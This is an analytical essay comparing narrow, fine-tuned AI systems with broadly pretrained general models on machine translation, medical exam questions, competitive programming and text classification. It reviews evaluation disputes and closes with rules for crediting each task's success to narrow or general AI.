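Researchers have worked on machine translation since the 1940s because people want translations, whereas they invented Winograd schemas purely as a test. By the late 2010s, networks trained only to translate were good enough for developers to compare them with professional translators. Strong translation systems therefore exist from both before and after the adoption of broad pretraining, which is not true of systems for Winograd schemas.

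### Why translation seemed to need general intelligence

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) contains the best-known argument that computers could not translate well. In its example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." The word "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and most languages have a different word for each. A reader picks the enclosure at once, because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could do the same.

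Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped launch the field, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who know things the surrounding text leaves out, such as the size of toy boxes. When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, Bar-Hillel thought it would take a universal encyclopedia and called the idea "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs can infer endless other facts, such as that it has more than five, and no one had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

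Bar-Hillel conceded that an article might contain no sentence of this kind, but argued that as long as such sentences sometimes appeared, a person would have to check the machine's output before anyone could treat it as equal to a qualified translator's. In answer to an earlier version of the argument, Masterman (1959) defended a lower standard, "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation. Nirenburg (1995) describes how Bar-Hillel's reasoning made world knowledge a precondition for machine translation.

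People who claim that translation is AI-complete accept this reasoning but not the conclusion that the task is hopeless. Everyday knowledge is enough to translate the trophy sentence into French, but other texts can be much harder. A detective story might have two teachers, a man and a woman, and end with "The teacher did it." To translate that line into Spanish, the translator has to solve the mystery in order to choose between "el profesor" for the man and "la profesora" for the woman. A writer could replace the mystery with almost any other puzzle, so a machine that translated every possible text correctly would have to solve them all.

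Few people need that from a translator. They want ordinary documents translated about as well as a professional would, and this is the task that researchers have tested. The argument for AI-completeness is much weaker for these documents, where the hard sentences may be rare.

### Networks trained on sentence pairs

The neural translation systems of the 2010s learned from pairs of sentences, each consisting of a source sentence and a human translation. An encoder converts the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. A decoder then writes the translation one token at a time, consulting the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole translation is

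P(translation | source) = P(w₁ | source) × P(w₂ | source, w₁) × P(w₃ | source, w₁, w₂) × …,

where w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second and so on. Developers train the network from scratch to make the human translations more probable.

Sentence pairs are scarce compared with text in a single language, so developers also use back-translation. To improve a Chinese-to-English system, they first train an English-to-Chinese network, use it to translate English news into Chinese, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. The Chinese in these pairs may be clumsy, but the decoder still learns to write English from genuine English text.

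Back-translation adds a great deal of ordinary text, but it is not pretraining as defined here, because the developers choose the text for translation and train the network on nothing else. Such a system is narrow in its task, though its subject matter can be broad, since sentence pairs come from parliaments, newspapers and websites. A network trained on tens of millions of these pairs could learn some facts about boxes and playpens without a specially written encyclopedia.

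Google moved its translation service to this kind of network in 2016. Wu, Schuster and colleagues described the system that year in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. They asked people to rate translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, Google's older system averaged 4.89, the neural one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese to English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. On these isolated sentences, the neural system closed about 88% of the gap to human translators from English to Spanish and 60% from Chinese to English.

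### The dispute over human parity

Two years later, Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, tested the system on news sentences from the 2017 edition of the annual translation competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They counted the system as equal to people if bilingual raters' scores showed no statistically significant difference between its translations and human ones. The raters saw one sentence at a time and scored how accurately each translation conveyed its meaning. Microsoft's best system and the professional translations it had commissioned both averaged about 69 out of 100, while the competition's reference translations averaged about 62.

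In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed professional translators the same machine and human translations and asked which version was more accurate and which was better English. The translators compared single sentences in some cases and whole documents in others.

| Question and material | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
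|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When judging accuracy, the professionals slightly preferred the machine translation if they saw single sentences, although the difference was not statistically significant. They clearly preferred the human translation if they saw whole documents. A system that translates each sentence separately can give the same company two different names, which readers can't notice from either sentence alone. But context does not explain everything, because the professionals preferred the human translation's English even in single sentences. Microsoft's raters could not report this preference because they scored only accuracy.

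Toral, Castilho and colleagues raised further objections in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). About half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, which tends to make a text simpler and easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than non-experts did. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), a joint paper by the two groups of critics, found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations and attributed the finding of parity to weaknesses in the evaluation. It recommended using professional raters, whole documents and texts originally written in the source language.

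At WMT in 2019, several systems appeared to match or beat human translators. One was Facebook's English-to-German news system, which was trained on sentence pairs and back-translated news, with no broad pretraining. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) repeated the comparison with more context and more proficient raters, and rejected every claim except parity from English to German. But *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), in which professional translators marked each error in the leading 2020 systems' output, found a clear preference for human translation in both English-to-German and Chinese-to-English.

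Whether machine translation systems had accomplished the task by 2019 depends on how the task is defined. If it was to convey the meaning of single news sentences between two major languages, a narrow system had done it. If it was to translate documents to the standard of a good professional, the systems came close in one or two directions but were plainly behind in Chinese, so the credit belongs to whichever models did it later.

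### Multilingual pretraining

In 2020, researchers at Facebook introduced mBART, which has the same encoder and decoder but was first pretrained on a broad task, restoring damaged text in 25 languages. They then fine-tuned separate copies on sentence pairs. They also trained the same network from scratch on those pairs, so the difference between the two scores shows the effect of pretraining. The scores are in BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference.

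| Direction | Sentence pairs | From scratch (F) | Pretrained and tuned (B) | B − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati to English | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 23.6 | 36.1 | 12.5 |
| Turkish to English | 207,000 | 12.2 | 22.5 | 10.3 |
| Romanian to English | 608,000 | 34.0 | 37.8 | 3.8 |
| English to German | 28 million | 30.9 | 30.5 | −0.4 |
| English to French | 41 million | 41.4 | 41.0 | −0.4 |

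The pattern agrees with the T5 experiment, where pretraining barely affected French. That result could have been due to T5's mainly English pretraining, but mBART was pretrained on German and French as well, and this did not improve its translation of them. Pretraining helped most for languages with some sentence pairs but not many. Both networks failed on Gujarati, which had only 10,000 pairs.

Without fine-tuning, mBART can only repair text, so its translation score is roughly zero. Under the Shapley rule, pretraining therefore gets credit for 6.25 of the 36.1 points for Vietnamese, which is half of the 12.5 points gained by adding it to fine-tuning. For French, its credit is −0.2 points, so all the credit goes to the sentence pairs.

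Systems trained for translation alone also improved on languages with little training data by learning many languages together. Meta's No Language Left Behind (NLLB) covered 200 languages in 2022. Its developers searched the web for sentences that were likely to be translations of each other, added back-translated text, and trained one network on everything, so that a language with few translated pairs could benefit from data in related languages. They also trained it to restore corrupted text, so translation was not strictly its only training task. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) still included the largest version among the leading systems in its comparison, alongside GPT-5 and Gemini.

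### Language models tuned for translation

Large language models changed the training developers had to add to build a translation system. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023), Xu, Kim and colleagues built ALMA from Meta's LLaMA 2. LLaMA 2 had learned mostly from English, so they first trained it on ordinary text in the languages they wanted to translate, and then on about 58,000 high-quality pairs of translated sentences. Across ten translation directions, the tuned models scored on average more than 12 BLEU points higher than the untuned LLaMA 2.

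The pairs came to roughly 12,000 per language, about as many as the Gujarati network had when it was trained from scratch and scored zero, so pretraining gets a much larger share of the credit than it did for mBART. In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 18 when prompted and 30 after tuning, and a model trained from scratch scores zero. Pretraining then gets ½ (18 + 30) = 24 of the 30 points, or 80%.

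The translation company Unbabel used a similar method to build Tower in 2024. It continued LLaMA 2's pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and sentence pairs, then tuned the model on translation and related tasks such as correcting a draft. Google released TranslateGemma, a tuned version of Gemma 3, in January 2026. On a test covering 55 language pairs, tuning lowered the error score of the 27-billion-weight model from 4.04 to 3.09. The tuned 12-billion-weight model scored 3.60, better than the untuned 27-billion-weight model. These scores may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Google used a close relative of the scoring program to reward translations during reinforcement learning.

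"Fine-tuning" can be an odd word for this stage. Qwen (2025), the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a commercial translator made by training its general model Qwen3 on "trillions" of multilingual and translation tokens, then applying reinforcement learning. Most models from a few years earlier used fewer tokens in their entire pretraining.

The untuned base models also saw translations during training. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training text of PaLM, a Google language model, and found more than 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages, in sources such as bilingual web pages. The from-scratch German network had about as many. In experiments with smaller models, removing such text substantially reduced translation quality, though the effect shrank as the models grew. PaLM's ability to translate from a prompt therefore came partly from translation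 data that nobody had deliberately included.

### How far tuning spreads across languages

A translation model can be general in subject matter but narrow in the languages it covers. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Chinese company Tencent compares its new translation models with earlier ones, general models and commercial services. The paper's main score averages ratings from a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, but models from both families are also in the comparison, so the table uses the paper's second score, which comes from an OpenAI model. "Thinking" models reason before they answer.

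| System | English and 31 other languages | English and 64 poorly resourced languages | Mandarin and five minority languages in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2, 30 billion weights (tuned) | 90.90 | 67.42 | 69.59 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion (tuned) | 91.37 | 87.15 | 70.17 |
| Tower-Plus, 72 billion (tuned) | 78.43 | 53.04 | 28.45 |
| Microsoft Translator (public service) | 87.50 | 78.35 | 50.99 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion (general) | 88.73 | 80.92 | 56.64 |
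| Qwen3.8-Max (general) | 92.12 | 88.89 | 64.36 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (general, thinking) | 91.80 | 88.08 | 71.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (general, thinking) | 93.21 | 90.83 | 70.17 |

Hy-MT3 gained less than half a point over its predecessor on the first group and almost 20 on the second. Tencent had raised the number of supported languages from 38 to 102, and the 64 it added are exactly those in the second group. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from training on those languages. The earlier version also had a broadly pretrained base, but did not learn them without that training. Tower-Plus has more than twice as many weights and scores far lower on both groups of poorly resourced languages.

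General models did well on the 64 languages without being tuned for translation, and the best of them beat every specialist. Mandarin and the minority languages, which include Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian, are harder for all the models. On these languages, the specialist beat every general model run without a thinking step, and only GPT-6.1-Sol beat it among those run with one.

AI judges produced all of these scores, and human judges are not fully consistent either. When ten professional annotators rated the same Chinese and English translations for Tencent, their scores for a given translation typically differed by about 16 points out of 100. They agreed with an expert standard on which of two translations was better 54.7% of the time on average, compared with 59.9% for the AI judge. Small score differences between good systems can therefore easily be noise.

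High averages also don't remove the need to check the output. Tencent found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of the earlier model's translations of real-world material, and reports that the new model cut the share with mistranslations by 43%. If both figures count the same kind of error, about a third of the new model's translations still have one. Bar-Hillel's translators would still have a human edit anything important.

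### Human rankings at WMT since 2024

By 2024, general models had moved to the top of WMT's human rankings. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not been specially tuned for translation, was among the winners in nine of 11 language pairs. Tower was the strongest of the submitted systems.

The 2025 competition addressed most of the objections to Microsoft's study. Professional annotators judged translations of whole documents originally written in the source language (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organisers also picked harder texts for the news, speech and social media sections. Participants submitted 36 of the 60 systems, most of which they built by fine-tuning language models. The organisers collected the other 24 from general models and online services.

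Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a language model that Tencent had tuned for translation, was the best system in the category for smaller models with published weights, where it was among the winners in ten pairs. The anonymised online translation services, such as those of the large technology companies, ranked below the leading language models.

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair when programs did the scoring, but human annotators placed it well below the top systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this could happen. Some systems write several translations and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest, so a similar program then overrates them.

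Human reference translations were in the winning group in only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, professionals reading whole documents preferred at least one system's translations to the reference, which is better evidence of parity than anything from 2018. This result applies to the references WMT paid for, which may not be the best a person can do. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) automatically ranked the next year's systems and placed machine translations corrected by people first and translations people wrote from scratch in the middle. The paper suggests that its automatic judge may score polished text too highly or penalize translations that follow the source closely too little.

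WMT (2026) planned to have people judge nearly every system, and added instructions to the texts, such as to use a formal tone or follow a glossary. LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026) lists average places in the human rankings for some of the models.

| Model | Type | Average place across language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 4.8 |
| Qwen-MT-Lumen | Tuned for translation | 6.8 |
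| GPT-5.5 | General | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 17.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | General | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | General | 35.1 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | General | 39.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | General | 41.5 |

The second entry is apparently *Lumen*, a model with 14.8 billion weights that Alibaba's researchers built on the design of the general Qwen3-14B. It placed far ahead of a newer general Qwen model almost twice its size. Tuning for translation is the obvious explanation for most of the difference, although the newer model isn't Lumen's base. The list leaves out many entries, including Wayfinder, a system that combines several models and checks their output. FACET placed Wayfinder near the top.

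An average rank also hides differences between languages. The 2026 competition included Ladin and Ligurian, two small languages of Italy, and Northern Sámi, from the far north of Europe. Lumen covers all three, but Tencent left them out when it tested Hy-MT3 on the same material. According to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, which reproduces the conference programme, one team adapted language models to Ligurian and Ladin and wrote about the limits of doing so, and another entered a system for Northern Sámi made from dictionaries and hand-written rules. Although the rest of the field has abandoned such methods, they are still worth trying for languages like these.

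*North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a model from the Canadian company Cohere, describes an expanded version of the 2024 test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 test as significantly harder. Translation still looks unsolved partly because the organisers keep making the test harder.

### What public translation services use

Public translation services have gradually moved in the same direction. Google used PaLM 2 to help add 110 languages to Google Translate in 2024, and began using Gemini for text translation between English and nearly 20 languages in December 2025. DeepL has offered a language model tuned for translation since July 2024. Microsoft lets business customers choose between its standard translation network and one of OpenAI's GPT models.

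Google Translate may use one kind of model for Spanish and another for a language with few speakers, so the name of a service is a poor guide to how it works. A judge classifying a result has to find out which model produced it and when.

### Classification by generation and language

The prediction that only a generally intelligent system could translate fails for ordinary documents in well-resourced languages, whichever date one picks for when machines succeeded. Facebook's 2019 network was not generally intelligent, and neither was Gemini 2.5 Pro by the standard of matching a well-educated adult across the board. The case for calling the systems narrow is stronger for the early results, which were achieved without broad pretraining, than for professional-quality translation of whole documents, where every system with good evidence behind it started from a broadly pretrained model. So the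 verdict for these languages depends on the quality required and on whether one chooses to count the first success or the best one.

There is less to dispute in languages with little training data. Training from scratch on a few thousand sentence pairs failed, and the large gains came from pretraining, from transferring what a network learned in some languages to others, or from both. This supports the general reading's claim about how people came to build good systems. It does not yet settle the dispute over professional-standard translation in the smallest languages, because there is little evidence from human evaluation.

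| Generation | Type of system | Well-resourced languages | Poorly resourced languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sentence pairs, 2016–2019 | Narrow | Narrow success on single news sentences; parity on documents disputed | No success where pairs were very few |
| Multilingual pretraining and tuning, from 2020 | Narrow use, broad base | Narrow, since pretraining added nothing to the largest datasets | Pretraining essential to much of the gain, but quality still low |
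| Language models tuned for translation, from 2023 | Narrow use, general base | Mixed success, close to the best general models | Mixed, and mostly limited to languages included in the tuning |
| General models with a prompt, from 2024 | General, with some translation data in training | General success, ahead of WMT's human references in many pairs | General lead in most languages tested, with professional quality unproven in the smallest |

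## Comparing fine-tuned specialists with later general models

In translation, general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook most of the systems that developers had tuned for the job. If a later general model matches a tuned specialist without the same tuning, the tuning was not necessary to reach that level, though it may have helped developers reach it sooner or more cheaply.

However, the later model is often larger than the specialist, its pretraining text is newer, and its developer may have trained it on the task without saying so. Matching the specialist's score therefore shows only that there was another way to reach it. If the general model falls short, a later one may still match the specialist. Comparing a specialist with its own base model avoids the difference in size, but measures only what the tuning added to that base.

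### Medical exam questions

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions, including some from the datasets it used for testing. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Nori, Lee and colleagues tried to beat that score with GPT-4 and a prompting method called Medprompt (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023).

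For each test question, Medprompt finds the five most similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt with their answers and worked explanations. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the right answer. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer as the final one.

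| Test | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4, five ordinary examples | GPT-4, Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 86.5% | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 81.8% | 75.2% | 82.0% |
| Anatomy | 84.4% | 80.0% | 89.6% |
| Professional medicine | 95.2% | 93.8% | 95.2% |

GPT-4 with ordinary examples scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the study's nine tests. With Medprompt, it scored higher on eight and tied on the other, although its lead on PubMedQA was one question out of 500.

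This is good evidence that GPT-4 could reach Med-PaLM 2's level without changes to its weights. Medprompt does use task data, though, because its examples come from labelled training questions. In a smaller experiment, the prompt contained only five examples, the same ones for every question, with explanations GPT-4 had written. Answering each question once, GPT-4 scored 86.9% on MedQA, about five questions more than Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4 had been public since March 2023, eight months before the Medprompt results, so the new element was the prompting.

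GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the questions. Nori and colleagues report that an earlier study found no sign of memorisation and similarly strong results on paywalled questions, but they accept that neither check rules out this possibility.

### Medical models and their own bases

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they came from. Most of the developers had continued pretraining on medical text such as research articles, so they were tuning for a field rather than a single test. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant. For the results in the last row for each kind of test, they also fine-tuned both the medical model and its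 general counterpart on that test's training questions.

| Kind of test | Method | Medical model better | No significant difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Zero-shot | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | Both models fine-tuned | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Patients' notes | Zero-shot | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
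| Patients' notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Patients' notes | Both models fine-tuned | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

With prompting alone, the medical models lost more often than they won. Some losses occurred because they didn't answer in the expected form. When the researchers allowed only the letters of the answer options, the zero-shot loss rate on knowledge tests fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. After both models were fine-tuned for the specific test, medical training improved scores on knowledge tests by an average of only 1.6 percentage points.

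The study also shows how easily a researcher could reach the opposite conclusion. If Jeong and colleagues had chosen prompts to suit only the medical models and had not accounted for chance differences, those models' zero-shot win rate on knowledge tests would have been 74.2% instead of 9.0%.

*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reported that medical models, including Clinical-Camel-70B, beat Llama 2 models of the same size on every reasoning dataset. Jeong and colleagues found that Clinical-Camel had an advantage on knowledge tests only when the prompt contained no examples. Zero-shot, it beat Llama 2 on 27.3% of the tests and lost on 9.1%, but with three examples it won on none and lost on 36.4%. Llama 2 70B had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of what the medical tuning added was probably practice at answering questions.

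*CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested models on critical reading of medical articles and found comparable scores for some newer pairs of medical and general models, such as Google's MedGemma and Gemma 3. Only one pair differed significantly.

Medical models also tend to fall behind because they were built on base models that are now old, which *BRIDGE* (2025) gives as one reason for their weaker results on clinical text. A later general model can score higher even when it is smaller. Jeong and colleagues note that Llama 3 with 8 billion weights outscored a 70-billion-weight medical Llama on a public leaderboard.

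*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%. The gap was similar (36.8% to 24.5%) on cases from January 2026, which were probably too recent to be in either model's training data, so memorisation doesn't explain it.

But the study goes too far in concluding that general models consistently outperform medical ones. Baichuan-M3 was well ahead of the general Gemini 3 Pro, at 18.3%, and MedGemma (5.9%) was close to Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.4%). An OpenAI model marked the answers, and it may have favoured the GPT models.

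In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. It did best at clinical classification and factual recall, and was less competitive at open-ended tasks such as planning a patient's care. In medical imaging, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models generalised poorly to rare kinds of image, and described general models as a workable alternative for those images.

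### Clinical products in 2026

Doctors mostly use products, and studies of those products disagree. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. AI models marked the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and three physicians rated each answer to 100 questions based on real queries. OpenEvidence has demanded a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann stands by the results. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, blinded raters at several centres also placed a general system, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, above OpenEvidence and another clinical tool.

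Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them, using 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. For each system they calculated

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons.

On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7%, against −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5.

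OpenEvidence supplied these questions and ran the survey, which only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed. Its users may also ask it the kinds of question it handles well, but that can't fully explain its lead, since it still had a win difference of 14.1% on questions from HealthBench, a separate test. The general models could search the web but had little clinical prompting, so the study compares them as a doctor would find them rather than at their best.

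Neither result isolates the effect of tuning, because a clinical product combines a model with search, sources and instructions. Some products contain general models. *Doctorina*, a clinical system described in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), passes work between several general OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5. If such a product outperformed GPT-5 used alone, the improvement might come entirely from how its developers arranged the parts.

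### Competitive programming

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison among OpenAI's own models. OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, by giving its general model o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems. It also designed a procedure for choosing which solutions to submit.

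The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and ran them on test inputs it had generated. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI measured how each addition affected the system's rating in simulated contests from the website CodeForces, where a higher rating means a stronger competitor.

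| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3, early version | 2724 |

The extra training accounts for 134 of the 541 points between o1 and the full o1-ioi, about a quarter. The hand-built selection procedure accounts for the rest, so most of what made this system a specialist was outside its weights. These shares depend on the order in which OpenAI added the parts.

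At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. A later version of o3 scored 395.64 on the same six problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 for which o3 had used the most computation. While reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one. This checking replaced part of what engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi.

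The hand-built procedure was therefore unnecessary for a gold-medal score, but training on programming may still have been necessary. OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi but didn't report how much of it was on programming. The contest took place after o3's training data ended, and a search of that data found none of the contest problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the score.

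When o1-ioi could submit all 10,000 programs it generated for each problem, it scored 362.14, just enough for gold. It had generated the programs it needed but couldn't identify them within the limit of 50 submissions.

Selection procedures remain useful for weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b. The method also generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups.

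### Text classification

Small tuned models do much better in text classification, which means assigning each text to one of a fixed set of categories. On a political science task, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that small tuned models outperformed general models 100 to 6,000 times their size. Performance fell as size increased, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the small models were the tuned ones. The commercial models included Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, their companies' cheaper lines, so a stronger general model might have narrowed the gap.

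*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar advantage for tuned models in classifying how Reddit users respond to misinformation. Scores are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights each category equally, with a maximum of 1. With the same category descriptions for every topic, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 zero-shot and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.42. Descriptions written for each topic made up part of the shortfall. Part of the general models' difficulty thus seems to have been working out what the researchers meant by each category, which tuned models can learn from labelled examples.

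Extraction, in which a model picks out particular items from a text, showed the same kind of gap in 2024. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* reports an F1 score of 71.3 out of 100 for GPT-4 on a test of finding disease names, compared with 90.0 for the best published system. GPT-4 is an old model now, so the gap may have closed.

Fine-tuned models do not always beat general ones at classification. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), general models matched or beat a BERT-like model tuned on a large set of labelled examples at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Tuned models beat most of the general ones at identifying a text's genre or topic, where the answer depends on guidelines set by whoever defined the categories. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature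 on when tuning works better than prompting, and suggests that some reported differences result from chance in the choice of test examples.

Most of these comparisons also give the general model no examples, while the tuned model may have had thousands. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) acknowledges that large models might do better with a few examples or some tuning. It also finds that large models use more energy, partly because they process instructions along with every text.

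Whether a specialist saves money depends on how much text there is to classify:

break-even number of texts = cost of labelling and tuning ÷ saving per text.

Suppose 3,000 labels cost $1,500 and the tuned model saves a tenth of a cent per text compared with a general model. The savings would cover the labeling cost after 1.5 million texts, or after more if general models get cheaper. A company sorting customer messages could reach that number quickly, but a researcher with only 20,000 documents would not reach it.

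A fine-tuned specialist and a general model can also be used together. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) used a fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort survey responses by topic and passed a response to GPT-3.5 only when RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 on everything. GPT-3.5 is several years old, so the saving will differ with current models.

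Tuned models tend to lose this advantage on texts unlike those they were tuned on. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers. When the only tuning data came from a different domain, large models did better zero-shot than after tuning. Tuning one 70-billion-parameter model slightly improved its grading of readability and conciseness but worsened its grading of factual accuracy.

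### When specialists keep their lead

Fine-tuned specialists generally remain competitive with later general models when the task is fixed and labelled data are plentiful, or when cost matters more than the last few points of accuracy. They fall behind when the inputs vary and the task needs broad knowledge. Three of the cases don't fit this pattern well.

General models matched the specialist at judging whether a text is positive or negative, even though this is a fixed task with plenty of labelled data. Ordinary text contains many opinions, so any model trained on it learns to recognise favourable ones. Labelled examples are more useful when they contain information that general training data lacks, such as one research team's rules for telling genres apart.

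Programming contests should also suit a specialist, because the problems have a standard form and a program can check the answers. But OpenAI could train o3 on such problems too. Task data gives a specialist a lasting advantage only if the developers of general models lack similar data or don't use it.

OpenEvidence is the hardest case to reconcile with this pattern, since doctors' questions are varied and need broad medical knowledge. If the results of Feng and colleagues are correct, a specialised product can beat general models on the kind of task where the pattern would lead us to expect it to lose. The studies with the opposite result make this uncertain, and even if the lead is real, tuning might not be the cause.

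### Credit for the earlier result

A later general model's score doesn't change how much tuning contributed to the specialist. The credit calculation compares versions of one network, and GPT-4 is a different network from PaLM 2, so the calculation doesn't include GPT-4's 90.2%. Tuning may have added a great deal to PaLM 2 even though GPT-4 scored well without it.

The comparison weakens one version of the narrow reading, which holds that such tasks require a purpose-built system. It does not show that the tasks require broad pretraining, because Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 both had it. The successful text classifiers also do not show that narrow training is enough, since models such as RoBERTa first learned from broad text.

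The order of events may still matter for a historical record. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 contest under the same conditions as the students, and tested o3 on the problems only after it ended.

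## Counting the record under different rules

Anyone counting the successes of narrow and general AI has to choose which system to credit for each task and which rule to use to classify it. A history of AI-complete tasks would credit the first system to do each one, while a survey of current technology would credit the best. Combining these two options with six plausible classification rules gives twelve counts. Across them, general AI has between zero and four successes on the six tasks below.

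### The rules

Every rule needs a bar, meaning the level of performance at which a task counts as done.

| Rule | When a success counts as general |
|---|---|
| Finished product | The system, as people use it, does a wide range of unrelated tasks |
| Pretraining needed | A network trained only on the task's own data can't reach the bar |
| Base model alone | The base model reaches the bar from a prompt, without further training |
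| Larger share | Pretraining gets more than half of the gain over an untrained network under the Shapley rule |
| Fractional credit | Pretraining's share of the gain goes to the general total and the rest to the narrow total |
| Three categories | The system has broad pretraining and does a wide range of tasks; a pretrained system tuned for one task or field is "adapted", and one without broad pretraining is narrow |

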